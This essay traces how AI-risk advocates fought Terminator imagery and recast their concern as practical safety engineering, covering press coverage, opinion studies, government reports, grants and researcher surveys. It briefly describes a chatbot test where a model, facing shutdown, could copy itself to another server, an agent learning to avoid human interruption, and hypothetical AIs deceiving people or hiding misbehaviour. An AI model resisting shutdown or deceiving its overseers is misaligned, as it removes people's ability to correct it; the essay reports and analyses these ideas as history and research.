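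The dispute also depends on whether the safety benefits last. *Conceptual issues in AI safety*, a 2018 essay, questioned whether solutions to nearer-term problems would carry over to later systems. If they do not, the safety gain is lost while any acceleration remains. Amodei had said he would be happy if his research proved to be ordinary machine learning, but anyone who accepts the objection about speed would consider that the worst result.

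## The campaign against Terminator imagery

For years, many editors illustrated articles about AI risk with stills from the *Terminator* films. In the films, a military computer system called Skynet starts a nuclear war to exterminate humanity, then sends androids with metal skeletons and red eyes to hunt the survivors. Advocates could choose their research problems and wording but not these pictures, which they thought misrepresented their argument and made it look silly. Many skeptics also wanted the pictures gone, though often because they rejected the argument itself.

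### The "Terminator centre" at Cambridge

In November 2012 the University of Cambridge announced plans for the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). The philosopher Huw Price, the astronomer Martin Rees and Tallinn founded it to study dangers from biotechnology, nanotechnology and climate change as well as AI. The press mostly wrote about robots. BBC News' *Risk of robot uprising wiping out human race to be studied* had a picture of a Terminator at the top and several sentences about Skynet. Fox News' *Terminator center to open at Cambridge University* called the centre's subject "Terminator studies". Even a restrained wire report by Hui (2012), *Cambridge to study technology's risk to humans*, opened with the question of whether computers could take over the world or whether that was just science fiction.

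Price had spoken carefully, saying he feared "machines that are not malicious, but machines whose interests don't include us" and wanted to move the subject forward "in the respectable scientific community". BBC News printed both remarks near the end of its story, well below the reference to the Terminator.

One reader checked the 16 news stories linked in a discussion on the LessWrong forum, *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge makes headlines* (2012). Eight had a picture from the Terminator films, and 11 mentioned the films in the text. Only *New Scientist* had neither a Terminator picture nor a reference to Arnold Schwarzenegger or HAL, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. The count is only a rough guide, because forum users had picked the stories and Google News listed 119 sources that day. In the same discussion, a project manager at the Future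 of Humanity Institute wrote that CSER had run a deliberate and well-orchestrated "media splash". He disliked one newspaper's story but was pleased that the term "existential risk" was spreading.

*Terminator studies and the silliness heuristic*, an Oxford ethicist's post for the Uehiro Centre, explains the problem with this attention. People decide quickly, from surface features, whether a claim deserves any thought. They dismiss claims that resemble something silly, whatever their merits, partly because taking such a claim seriously would make them look foolish. The post argues that education and status don't prevent this, and that important people may be especially worried about looking foolish. Journalists use images everyone knows and copy one another's stories, so robots keep appearing in coverage even when researchers explain that they fear something else.

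He listed four ways to avoid being dismissed and saw a drawback in each. Researchers could use bland language, but then the public and funders might not care. They could talk only to important people, but important people dismiss silly ideas just as quickly. They could play down everything radical, but they would soon try to silence colleagues who mentioned the radical parts. The fourth way, which he preferred, was to lead people slowly from one sensible claim to the next, but he thought this might take a lifetime. FLI's 2015 open letter came close to the first method, and "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" combined the third and fourth.

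### Consciousness, malice and robots

*The Top Myths About Advanced AI*, a web page by the Future of Life Institute (FLI), is the institute's fullest account of the errors in these pictures. Its example is the headline "Stephen Hawking warns that rise of robots may be disastrous for mankind", usually printed above an evil-looking robot with a weapon. FLI jokes that such articles are impressive because they sum up the scenario that AI researchers don't worry about. FLI identifies three errors in them.

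The first misconception is that machines become dangerous when they become conscious. The Future of Life Institute replies that a driverless car that hits someone does the same harm whether or not it has feelings. A machine can also have a goal without feelings, in the sense that a heat-seeking missile has the goal of hitting its target.

The second error is the assumption that a dangerous AI would be malicious. FLI, like Hawking in his Reddit answers, is worried about competence. People don't generally hate ants, but if they are building a hydroelectric dam and an anthill is in the way, the ants drown. This is the instrumental convergence argument without the jargon, and it depends on the same premises, that the builders are far more powerful than the ants and that their goal takes no account of them.

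The third error is assuming that a dangerous AI needs a robot body. According to FLI, a misaligned superintelligence would need only an internet connection to cause harm. It might outsmart financial markets, manipulate leaders or develop weapons that people cannot understand. Even if nobody could build robots, it could pay people to do its work without telling them what the work was for.

On its myths page, FLI corrects the film's errors but keeps the claim about catastrophe. The danger it describes is no smaller, since a robot army would at least be visible and people could shoot at it. FLI also argues openly that humans control tigers by being smarter, so if we stop being the smartest on the planet, "we might also cede control". The open letter had contained no such argument.

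The rest of the page is more conciliatory. FLI writes that nobody knows when superhuman AI will arrive, and repeats the comparison with home insurance. It sympathises with Brooks and other roboticists who feel that tabloids have demonised them. It also says that Ng cares about AI safety, despite his remark about overpopulation on Mars, but that he puts near-term problems first because he expects superhuman AI later. FLI is less careful in the reading list at the end, which includes an article headed "Stephen Hawking Is Worried About Artificial Intelligence Wiping Out Humanity" and an e-book that it recommends for a "Terminator" scenario "more plausible than the movie version".

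### Rebuttals, requests and new pictures

FLI also answered journalists directly. In April 2016, *When AI Journalism Goes Bad* (Conn, 2016) replied to two articles in *Slate*. In one, Michael Chorost had argued that an AI without feelings cannot want anything, and that one with feelings would learn morality because people would punish it for behaving badly. Conn answered that AlphaGo, which had just beaten a champion at Go, wins without wanting to, and that Microsoft Office marks spelling mistakes without caring about spelling. Conn added that a superintelligent system could learn, as children do, to avoid punishment by not getting caught. Within a few paragraphs, Conn had moved from correcting a mistake about feelings to describing something close to Bostrom's treacherous turn.

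The other article, by Adam Elkus, accused Russell of working on how to give machines human values while ignoring whose values they should be. Conn pointed to a talk at CERN in which Russell had listed that difficulty. Conn also warned that researchers would struggle to raise money if the public came to dislike their field, the same complaint skeptics had made about advocates.

Some researchers set conditions for interviews. Teemu Roos, a Finnish professor of AI, says in FCAI's *Sci-fi imagery linked to artificial intelligence tells the wrong story* that he warns journalists not to use Terminator images if they ever want to interview him again. He compares AI to the economy, another abstract subject, which editors illustrate by showing the people it affects.

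Institutions with wider interests later took up the complaint. In 2018 the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, published a study of AI narratives with a Cambridge research centre. It found that popular stories tend towards extremes of hope and fear and usually give the machine a human body. Better Images of AI, a non-profit project that began in 2021, offers editors free alternatives to stock pictures of robots and glowing brains. In the Reuters Institute's *What's wrong with the robots?*, Maggie Mustaklem of the Oxford Internet Institute asks why editors use robots to illustrate stories about technology that has nothing to do with them. AIhub published a similar criticism of military AI coverage, which shows humanoid machines marching in ranks or pressing nuclear buttons with angry expressions, as if they had emotions.

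Most of these critics wanted the public to understand AI as it was. They could agree with FLI about the pictures without having any view on superintelligence.

### The skeptics' reason

LeCun, like the advocates, disliked the pictures. The A.V. Club's *Facebook's AI head wants us to stop worrying about Terminators* reported a 2017 interview in which he said that press articles about AI used to carry a Terminator "100 percent" of the time. He was glad to see fewer of them because he thought researchers were very far from building anything of the kind. "In terms of general intelligence we're not even close to a rat," he said, and he saw no danger in the immediate or even the medium term.

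LeCun returned to his argument about evolved drives two years later in *Don't Fear the Terminator*, a Scientific American article he wrote with the neuroscientist Anthony Zador. They used elephants to show that intelligence need not bring a drive to dominate. Female Asian elephants are highly intelligent and live in cooperative groups with no clear hierarchy. Male elephants do fight for dominance, over mates, which suggested to Zador and LeCun that the drive to dominate depends more on testosterone than on intelligence. They expected an AI to serve whatever goals people gave it.

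Advocates agree with much of this. FLI also says that intelligence does not make a machine hostile, and Bostrom's orthogonality thesis separates intelligence from goals. The two sides disagree about what happens after people have given a machine its goal. Zador and LeCun conclude that the robots "will remain under our command". FLI answers with the example of the dam, whose builders can drown ants without any instinct to dominate them. So when someone in these years said that AI was nothing like the Terminator, a listener could not tell whether the speaker thought the real danger was subtler or that there was hardly any.

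Bengio's views were closer to LeCun's at the time, although he had signed FLI's letter and the Asilomar principles. In *Why Terminator*, a BBC News article about the 2019 release of *Terminator: Dark Fate*, he said the films did not fit the current understanding of how people build AI. He thought superintelligent systems were very far off and that there might be fundamental obstacles to building them. He was more worried about inequality, surveillance and war. Joanna Bryson, an AI ethics researcher, suggested that editors show the cubicles of the people who develop AI. The reporter thought this was a fair point but asked readers whether they would have clicked on the story without its killer robot.

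The dispute about survival instincts continues. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) criticises Hinton for telling audiences that chatbots "want to survive like we do". He was describing a test in which researchers told a chatbot to promote renewable energy at all costs, then let it read an email saying that the company would shut it down because of that goal. The email also described how the chatbot might copy itself to another server. Hinton defended his reading with an argument about subgoals much like Bostrom's. His critics can reply that the researchers had given the chatbot nearly all of the plan.

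### Frightening images that advocates used

In June 2016 Laurent Orseau of DeepMind and Stuart Armstrong of the Future of Humanity Institute published "Safely Interruptible Agents", a mathematical paper on switching off learning systems. They imagined a warehouse robot that can sort boxes indoors or do the more valuable work of fetching them from outside. When it rains, a person stops the robot and carries it in. If fetching earns 10 points a day, sorting earns 6, and rain ruins half of the outdoor days, outdoor work averages only 5 points, so the robot learns to stay inside even on dry days. Its owner only wanted to keep it out of the rain, but has taught it to avoid the place where people interrupt it.

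Orseau and Armstrong showed how to keep human interruptions from changing what an agent learns to prefer. They also showed that one common learning method already had this property. They did not claim that anyone could stop a superintelligence this way. Journalists wrote that Google, DeepMind's owner, was developing a kill switch, or a "big red button", for dangerous AI. The headlines overstated the result, but "big red button" was the researchers' own phrase, from the paper's abstract. Few newspapers would have covered a paper on reinforcement learning without the science-fiction framing, which also conveyed the central question of how to build a machine that does not learn to resist its off switch.

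Advocates went much further with *Slaughterbots*, a short film that FLI and Russell released in November 2017. An executive on stage shows off a drone that fits in his palm, recognises a face and fires a small explosive charge into the target's skull. Swarms of the drones then kill politicians and students. Russell appears at the end to say the technology already exists in separate parts. Campaigners showed the film at a United Nations meeting on autonomous weapons in Geneva, and it drew more than two million views online. Paul Scharre, a defence analyst, called the scenario implausible and accused its makers of scaremongering. Russell and several colleagues wrote a reply defending it.

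The film is technically consistent with the myths page. Its drones are neither conscious nor malicious, and people send them to kill. With weapons, the machine's body is part of the danger. But FLI was now using killer robots to scare people, ten months after negotiating careful principles at Asilomar. It seems to have chosen its approach to suit the audience. Researchers who might join the field needed a problem they could respect, while diplomats and voters needed a reason to care about a treaty that had made little progress.

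Other opponents of these weapons had made that choice years before, when they named their coalition the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. For *Rethinking the Political Science Fiction Nexus*, Carpenter interviewed leaders of such campaigns and attended their events to study how science fiction affected their work. In an earlier survey, Carpenter found that Americans supported a ban campaign about as much under that name as under a neutral description. The name did seem to affect media coverage of the campaign.

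### What studies of coverage and opinion found

Advocates and skeptics both assumed that the press made AI look frightening. Fast and Horvitz (2016) tested this assumption in *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*. Horvitz, of Microsoft, had signed FLI's letter. The two researchers searched more than three million *New York Times* articles, published from January 1986 to May 2016, and took the roughly 8,000 paragraphs that contained "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot". They paid three online workers to read each paragraph, rate its attitude from pessimistic to optimistic and mark which hopes and fears from a list it expressed.

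Over the thirty years, optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one, and both kinds became much more common after 2009. The share of AI articles that mentioned the fear of losing control of AI also grew, to more than three times its 1980s level. Advocates and skeptics could both find support in these trends, since most coverage was optimistic but the particular fear they argued about was spreading.

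The tripling rests on few cases. Workers marked only 231 paragraphs from three decades of coverage as expressing fear of losing control of AI, and Fast and Horvitz counted a paragraph if just one of three workers had marked it. They checked this rule on another fear, military uses of AI, and found that about 19% of the marked paragraphs did not express it. At that rate, about 44 of the 231 would be mistakes. They also gave "Skynet or 'Ex Machina' scenarios" as examples of loss of control, so a paragraph about a killer robot and a careful summary of Bostrom would count alike. Their figures therefore cannot show whether journalists were describing the argument badly or just more often. They studied only the text of one serious newspaper, not pictures or tabloids.

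In *Sentiment Analysis of the News Media on Artificial Intelligence*, Garvey and Maskal (2020) tested whether news coverage of AI was negative. They called the belief that negative coverage, especially pictures from the films, had caused public worry about AI "Terminator Syndrome". Using Google software to score the emotional tone of news text from 1956 to 2018, they found no support for the claim that it was negative. They feared that scientists who believed otherwise would avoid talking to journalists and the public.

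Automatic scoring can cover six decades with little labour, but it measures whether the words are positive or negative. Fast and Horvitz had avoided it because it doesn't capture optimism or pessimism about the future. An enthusiastic report on a powerful new robot can score well even with a picture of a metal skull above it. Garvey and Maskal therefore have good evidence against the idea that AI news was generally hostile, but much weaker evidence about the pictures. Samuel, Khanna and colleagues (2025) start from the opposite view in their analysis of nearly 70,000 headlines, which examines how alarmist language contributes to negative perceptions of AI. Headlines may well be more frightening than the articles under them.

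In the Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, several industry researchers still complain of relentlessly negative coverage obsessed with "killer robots". Studies of the coverage suggest the opposite, including Brennen and colleagues' finding that industry dominated British AI news. People probably remember a Terminator reference better than they remember product announcements, which may explain the complaints.

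Writing on the site Good Authority, Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter, political scientists at the University of Massachusetts, described an experiment on whether such images change people's minds. They asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans about autonomous weapons and about which science-fiction films and series they had seen. Half answered the film questions first, which put killer robots in their minds before they gave their opinions on autonomous weapons. Young and Carpenter also varied whether they called the weapons "killer robots".

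Neither change had a significant effect on the sample as a whole. People who had watched a lot of science fiction opposed the weapons more, and more strongly still if they had answered the film questions first. But this held only for the most devoted viewers. When people who opposed the weapons explained why in their own words, they rarely mentioned films and gave moral or tactical reasons instead.

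With 500 people in each half, the margin of error on the difference between two percentages near 50% is about six points, so the experiment could have missed a small effect. Another factor, such as age or politics, may explain the link between watching science fiction and opposing the weapons, because people chose which films they watched. The extra reaction among devoted viewers is better evidence because the order of the questions was random, though it comes from a small part of the sample. The experiment also concerned weapons that many people find frightening whatever they are called, so it does not show how Terminator imagery would affect a reader who had never heard of misaligned AI.

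None of the three studies tested whether Terminator pictures make people laugh at AI risk, which the Oxford post on silliness predicted and which worried advocates most. They measured gloom, tone and opposition. A direct test would give AI researchers or grant officers the same article with and without a Terminator picture and ask whether AI risk deserved funding. The studies also don't show whether the campaign reduced the number of Terminators in the press. LeCun's impression that the number had fallen by 2017 is about the best evidence on that.

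### Yglesias's case for the comparison

In 2022 the journalist Matthew Yglesias argued that advocates should stop distancing themselves from the *Terminator* films. He had once asked the reporter Kelsey Piper on a podcast whether AI risk was like *Terminator 2*. She answered that it bore little resemblance to the film, and that films about robots with a deep loathing for humanity had damaged the cause. The blogger skluug objected in *AI risk is like Terminator; stop saying it's not* (2022) that Skynet has no such loathing. In the first film it sees all people as a threat, and in the second it fights back because its operators panic and try to switch it off, which is an example of instrumental convergence.

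Yglesias developed the point in Slow Boring's *The case for Terminator analogies*. He conceded that most people remember Schwarzenegger with a shotgun, and that an advocate who seemed to be warning about that would sound like an idiot. He thought the useful part of the story happens offscreen, where people build a system smarter than themselves, give it an instruction and find out too late how it interprets that instruction. He thought the films were also right about politics. Sarah Connor, the heroine, blows up the company that is developing Skynet, but competing armies will keep building such systems, so somebody has to work out how to build a safe one. He added that few people will read *Superintelligence* and that he had only skimmed it himself.

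skluug also thought the denials were dishonest. If advocates believe that AI might kill everyone, they should admit that this resembles a famous film in which AI nearly kills everyone. Otherwise listeners will hear "it's not like *Terminator*", then hear something that sounds exactly like it, and wonder what the speaker is hiding. He gave an example of a denial that had changed the claim. In an article for Vox, Dylan Matthews wrote that AI disaster would be "creepier" than the films, and described one of Christiano's scenarios as machines gaining influence by persuading people. Christiano replied that by influence he also meant control of the military, and that this scenario "really is more like Terminator".

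The best reply is that even Skynet teaches several wrong lessons.

| In the films | In the advocates' argument |
|---|---|
| Skynet fights back when its operators try to switch it off | The same, because a system that is off cannot reach its goal |
| It turns dangerous after becoming "self-aware" | Consciousness makes no difference |
| The military has given it control of nuclear weapons | A system could begin with an internet connection and hire or deceive people |
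| It attacks openly, and people fight it for decades | It might cooperate until resistance was hopeless |

Someone who learns about AI risk from Skynet could reasonably conclude that the solution is to keep computers away from missiles and watch for signs of consciousness. Neither would help with a commercial system whose designers gave it the wrong objective. skluug's reply, that real AI risk is then "worse than Terminator", is fair, but the speaker still has a lot to correct.

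Yglesias in effect accepts this. In the small talk he recommends, a stranger asks a safety researcher whether the work is "like the Terminator". The researcher says "Basically!" and then explains that the worry is about a defence system that identifies humanity as the threat, not about androids with shotguns. That may work well in conversation, where the researcher can see which part the stranger has misunderstood, but the editors who illustrated the Cambridge story in 2012 had only a picture, which showed the android.

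## What legitimacy the moderate message gained

Advocates wanted AI researchers, funders and governments to treat their concern as worth serious work, and from 2016 there were signs that they were doing so. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety* describes 2016 as a year when the subject kept getting more mainstream, and lists "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", Russell's new centre at Berkeley, an industry partnership and the Obama administration's interest. Several of these developments were under way before the paper came out on 22 June, so it cannot have caused them all.

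### Etzioni's praise and the press coverage

In an August 2016 interview, Amodei told Baum that people had liked the paper even more than he expected (transcript in Conn 2016). Amodei described the reactions of the press, AI researchers and people worried about long-term risk. He remembered headlines like "Google Gets Practical About AI Concerns" and no alarm about killer robots. His best evidence from researchers was that Etzioni, a prominent skeptic, had called the authors the right people asking the right questions.

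Etzioni did say this to MIT Technology Review, but he added, "As for the right answers—time will tell." He had complained that discussions of AI's dangers were too vague for scientists to work on, and he thought the paper's scenarios were specific enough for real research, though he thought it unclear whether the experiments would be of practical use. The paper did not persuade him that AI threatened humanity. In a 2016 interview with GeekWire, he called the existential risk "just way overblown" and said an asteroid was much more likely to wipe out life. In *AI Is not out to Get Us*, a Scientific American interview published after the paper's release, he did see an eventual need for "guardian" programs to keep other AI programs in check. Three months after praising the paper, he published his survey of AAAI's fellows under a headline denying that experts saw a threat.

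Amodei was mostly right about the press, though a little generous. MIT Technology Review wrote that Google was trying to "carve out a middle way" between talk of doom and the view that such talk harms the field. Boing Boing's *Cataloging the problems facing AI researchers is a cross between a parenting* (2016) compared the problems to those in a parenting manual, which Amodei thought apt. Gizmodo mocked the paper, thanking Google for protecting grandma's vase and wondering why the researchers had chosen a cleaning robot instead of a "sentient superintelligence that wants to enslave us". Household examples were not frightening, but they could also make the problems seem trivial.

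Android Authority's writer explained Bostrom's control problem, observed that Google had been careful to pick fairly harmless examples, and warned that failure could mean "existential catastrophe". A handful of articles on technology sites cannot represent all the coverage, and Google's name would have drawn reporters to almost any paper on the subject. But the articles suggest that journalists could find Bostrom's argument in the paper if they already knew it, and would otherwise take the paper to be about housework.

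Advocates welcomed the paper. Krakovna (2016), in *New AI Safety Research Agenda From Google Brain*, called it a milestone and said its problems mattered for both near-term and long-term safety. A newsletter on the website of the Future of Life Institute (2016) shared the good news that Eric Schmidt, chairman of Google's parent company, had written that doomsday scenarios deserved thoughtful consideration and that the right course was "to get to work". In the same article, as quoted by The Robot Report, Schmidt called the long-term concerns hypothetical and "far outweighed by our excitement for the endless possibilities". Like Etzioni, he supported the research without sharing the fear behind it, and advocates passed on the supportive part of what he had written.

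### The White House workshops

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy announced a series of workshops on AI in May 2016, weeks before the paper appeared. One of them, held with Carnegie Mellon University on 27 and 28 June, was about safety and control. Carnegie Mellon University (2016) illustrated the problem with a self-driving car driving through roadworks on a rainy night, and said that systems that keep learning would be even harder to make safe. The programme in Carnegie Mellon University's *Recorded Sessions* (2016) lists Horvitz, Amodei and Richard Mallah of FLI among the speakers on the technical day. Advocates took part as experts, alongside researchers from government and industry.

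Some researchers Conn heard at that summer's four symposia insisted on short-term issues and wanted nothing to do with superintelligence. But in describing their own research, they kept raising control, transparency and bias, which Conn thought would matter for advanced systems too. Conn took this as a sign that the two camps had more in common than they realised. They did share problems to work on, but a researcher can study control to keep a factory robot from hurting somebody without seeing any link to human extinction.

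The White House also asked the public for comments and received 161. MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016) reproduces excerpts about safety and long-term outcomes. These show how organisations separated near-term safety from superintelligence, but they aren't a representative sample of opinion, because MIRI chose them and warned that it had cut important context.

| Respondent | On current risks | On superintelligence |
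|---|---|---|
| AAAI | Safety research is "urgently needed", and someone should fund a discipline of AI safety engineering | Most AI researchers are skeptical |
| The AI group of the Association for Computing Machinery | Exaggerated belief in AI can lead people to use it carelessly | Decades away, and may never happen |
| US Chamber of Commerce | Look closely at how people misuse AI or make mistakes with it | Fear of rogue AI assumes that machines can become sentient |
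| Niskanen Center, a think tank | Companies are already making serious efforts | "Fanciful doomsday scenarios" have no place in policy discussions |
| Bostrom's institute at Oxford | Four "shovel ready" research topics | The reason for choosing those topics |

X, Google's former research laboratory, endorsed all five problems in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" as "the right technical challenges" for anyone making safer products. Bostrom's four topics included two of these problems, scalable oversight and reward hacking, under the same names. He was now using the engineers' vocabulary, though he still told the government that he cared about them because of the long term. Andrew Critch of MIRI conceded less. He thought building something to see what happens was useful for current machine learning but the wrong way to approach a superintelligent machine, and he wanted researchers to learn to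 look for flaws as security experts do.

AAAI went further than FLI's open letter by suggesting that the government consider limiting how fast AI systems may make decisions in some settings. It also told the government that losing control of an AI system is "no different from loss of control of other autonomous or semi-autonomous systems". AAAI thus framed loss of control as an accident, but left out the advocates' main claim that a sufficiently capable system would resist people's attempts to regain control.

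### The October 2016 report

The National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, published on 12 October 2016, discussed superintelligence on one page. It described an intelligence explosion that could leave humans "no longer in control of their destiny at best and extinct at worst", and noted that some industry leaders had recently drawn attention to such fears. It concluded that these long-term concerns "should have little impact on current policy". It also agreed with what it called the consensus of private-sector experts that general AI, meaning AI at least as capable as people across all mental tasks, was at least decades away.

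They mainly argued that the government should adopt "almost exactly the same policies" in the near to medium term whether or not the fears were justified. The best preparation for speculative risks, in their view, was to deal with current problems of security, privacy and safety, while also investing in research on longer-term capabilities. They said it was prudent to give harmful superintelligence "some attention", but that it should not be the main driver of policy.

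Steinhardt and Amodei had used this overlap between short-term and long-term work to win support for research, but the White House treated it as a reason to leave superintelligence out of policy. That omission matters little if the two kinds of work overlap almost completely, but Steinhardt had warned that they might not. For example, limits on building very capable systems make sense mainly to someone who accepts the catastrophic-risk case, so a government that plans only for the overlap will not consider them.

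Twenty-five pages later, the Council reprinted the paper's list of five problems at length, including the examples of the vase, the hidden messes and the wet mop. It mentioned that several workshop speakers had cited the paper and that its first author had spoken. It then summarized the overall problem by asking, "how can we give intelligent machines common sense?" Amodei had also talked about common sense, but the question is an incomplete summary of the paper. If a robot causes harm because it lacks common sense, a smarter robot should cause less. Bostrom and Russell had argued that a system could understand exactly what people want and still pursue the objective they had written.

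Officials still included a short passage on long-term safety and value alignment in a companion plan for federal AI research. They asked for research on confining systems during evaluation and on keeping systems safe if they can rewrite their own software. This put the subject on an official research agenda, though the plan set no budget for it.

MIRI called the report "very promising", which seems fair given how little attention governments had paid to the subject before. In *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI*, Hibbard (2016) criticized the officials for comparing AI's promise to that of mobile computing. He suspected that they knew better but did not want to alarm the public, though he offered no evidence of their motives.

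President Obama discussed the subject with *Wired* around the same time. He had told his national security team to worry more about near-term threats, but he thought it prudent to look for benchmarks that would show general intelligence approaching, so that future generations could "see it coming and figure it out". He associated the worry about superintelligent machines with "folks like Elon Musk". The engineers' paper had reached the people writing about safety, and the White House put the engineers' problems on its agenda while setting aside the celebrities' warning.

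### Safety teams, workshops and an industry partnership

OpenAI and DeepMind had the best-known early safety teams in industry. Advocates did not need the reframing to persuade the people in charge of either laboratory, who already took the stronger argument seriously. OpenAI's founders, who included Musk, made safe AI one of its aims when they announced it in December 2015, and Amodei joined the following summer. DeepMind's co-founder Shane Legg had been writing about the dangers of machine superintelligence for years. In late 2016 DeepMind hired several safety researchers, including Krakovna and Jan Leike, later a co-author of the 2017 paper on learning from human preferences.

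The moderate message may have helped with recruiting. Amodei said in August 2016 that both newcomers to machine learning and people already in the field had been telling him they wanted to work on safety. He thought the share of researchers doing so had been too low a year earlier but was improving. He had not met anyone who said that nobody should work on these problems. Baum suggested that indifference might be the larger obstacle. He remembered engineers who listened politely to talk of social impact and then told him to get back to work.

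The 2016 paper influenced what these teams studied. In November 2017 Leike, Krakovna and others at DeepMind published "AI Safety Gridworlds", a set of simple test environments in which an agent moves around a grid. The environments covered eight problems, four of which came almost directly from the 2016 paper: side effects, reward hacking, distributional shift and safe exploration.

Workshops are a better sign of wider acceptance, because conference committees have to approve them. Steinhardt and others ran "Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild" at ICML, one of the two main machine learning conferences, in the week "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" appeared, so they must have planned it before the paper came out. They held another that December at the other main conference, NIPS (now NeurIPS). By 2021 safety workshops had become regular events at NeurIPS, ICML and AAAI, according to Dean,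 Gilbert and colleagues in *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research* (2021). They still called the field "nascent" and pointed out that it had no independent conference, unlike research on fairness in machine learning, which had also begun with workshops.

On 28 September 2016 Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft announced the Partnership on AI. Its first theme was "safety-critical AI", and others included fairness, jobs and cooperation between people and machines. The companies gave health care and transport as examples of safety-critical areas, and superintelligence was not a theme. The board named in January 2017 included LeCun, Amodei and Kambhampati, who criticised Musk's warnings that July. They could work together on safety as the companies defined it while disagreeing about existential risk.

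### Open Philanthropy's grants

In the spring of 2016, before "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" came out, Open Philanthropy announced that AI risk would be a major priority. It saw at least a 10% chance that within 20 years AI would transform the world as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution had, and it thought that misuse or an accident could then cause a global catastrophe. Because Open Philanthropy had already accepted the case for catastrophic risk, its grants are poor evidence that the moderate message won anyone over.

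But practical research problems did affect its decision. Its largest reservation had been that early work on such a distant technology might be futile. More conversations about technical problems convinced it that there was substantial work worth doing, and on 24 June it added a link to the new paper there in its argument. It also wanted top AI researchers to take leading roles, and worried that publicity about the risks had already contributed to inaccurate press coverage and could bring premature regulation.

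| Date | Recipient | Grant |
|---|---|---|
| August 2016 | Russell's centre at Berkeley | $5,555,550 |
| September 2016 | MIRI | $500,000 |
| March 2017 | OpenAI | $30,000,000 |
| May 2017 | Percy Liang's group at Stanford | $1,337,600 |
| July 2017 | Bengio's institute in Montreal | $2,400,000 |
| October 2017 | MIRI | $3,750,000 |

The three university grants totaled about $9.3 million and helped establish safety as a subject that professors and doctoral students could work on. The Montreal grant is the most telling, because Bengio thought superintelligence was very far off but was still willing to do safety research. But researchers need money, so accepting a grant does not show that they agree with the donor's reasons for giving it.

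The grant to OpenAI was larger than the other five combined, but it is the weakest evidence that advocates persuaded outsiders. Open Philanthropy disclosed that Amodei and Christiano, who both worked at OpenAI, were also its own technical advisers and shared a house with Karnofsky. The grants to MIRI suggest that support was not limited to moderate work. In 2016 Open Philanthropy had strong reservations about MIRI's research and gave it a modest sum. A year later, after a machine-learning researcher from outside the advocates' circle had praised one of MIRI's mathematical papers, it gave much more.

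### Surveys of AI researchers

In mid-2016, about when the paper appeared, AI Impacts and its partners surveyed people who had published at NIPS and ICML. They asked how much society should prioritise AI safety research, relative to how much it did then, with five answers from "much less" to "much more". "When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?" (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reported the results. Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues asked a similar question in 2019 for "Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence", and AI Impacts repeated its own question in 2022 and 2023.

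| Survey | People sampled | Respondents | Response rate | Wanted safety prioritised more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Authors at NIPS and ICML | 352 | 21% | 49% |
| 2019 | Authors at NeurIPS and ICML | 524 | 17% | 68% |
| 2022 | Authors at NeurIPS and ICML | 738 | 17% | 69% |
| 2023 | Authors at six leading AI venues | 2,778 | 15% | 70% |

Support rose by about 20 percentage points in three years and then stayed level at 70%. Support may still have grown after that, because respondents were asked whether they wanted more safety research than there was at the time. Someone who said yes in both 2019 and 2023 wanted a higher total in 2023, since the amount of research had grown in between. However, between 79% and 85% of the people invited to each survey did not answer, and those interested in the subject may have been more likely to answer.

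AI Impacts also defined safety research broadly. Its examples included making machine learning easier to interpret, formal verification, policy research and work on long-term existential risks. A respondent worried about self-driving cars could therefore give the same answer as one worried about extinction.

AI Impacts also asked a question closer to the advocates' own argument. It showed respondents a passage by Russell about systems that push variables missing from their objective to extreme values, and asked whether it pointed to an important problem. In 2016, 39% called the problem very important or among the most important in the field, but 63% thought it was less valuable to work on then than other problems in AI, and only 8% thought it was more valuable. By 2022, 58% called it at least very important and 27% thought it was more valuable to work on. In 2023, 54% still called it at least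 very important.

Researchers' estimates of the danger changed much less. AI Impacts asked in all three of its surveys for the probability that the long-run effect of human-level AI would be "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)". The median answer was 5% each time, which is high for such an outcome. Because it did not rise, growing fear of extinction probably does not explain why more researchers wanted safety work.

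### Safety's share of AI research

Publications are a stricter test than survey answers, because a respondent can say that society should do more without doing anything about it. The Emerging Technology Observatory at Georgetown University counted about 30,000 articles on AI safety from 2017 to 2022, about 2% of all AI research. Yearly output grew about fourfold over that period. In a 2025 update covering 2018 to 2023, it counted about 45,000 articles, again about 2% of the total.

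These totals include studies of robustness and interpretability by people who may never have thought about superintelligence, so a count limited to catastrophic risk would be far smaller. Even counted this broadly, safety research grew quickly in absolute terms without becoming a large part of the field, although most researchers who answered the surveys wanted more of it.

### The message or AI progress

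Other developments were also making the concern respectable during these years. In March 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, by four games to one, a win many experts had expected to take another decade. AAAI complained in its submission to the White House that successes such as AlphaGo had led people to believe, wrongly, that AI systems had general intelligence. Language models later did far more to make powerful AI easy to imagine. Musk, Open Philanthropy and the large laboratories funded research on its risks.

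If AI progress were the main cause of growing support for safety research, that support should rise as researchers come to expect human-level AI sooner, with a clear jump after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. If the moderate message were the main cause, support should rise soon after 2015–2017 even if those expectations stay the same, and it should rise more for safety engineering than for the long-term argument.

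Judging roughly by AI Impacts' forecasts, the timing of the rise in support for safety research fits the moderate message better than it fits alarm about approaching superintelligence. In 2016 the aggregate forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2061. The date was 2060 in the 2022 forecast and 2047 in the 2023 forecast. Support rose most between 2016 and 2022, when the forecast barely changed, and changed little between 2022 and 2023, when the date moved 13 years closer. Chatbots also cannot have caused a rise that had already happened by 2019.

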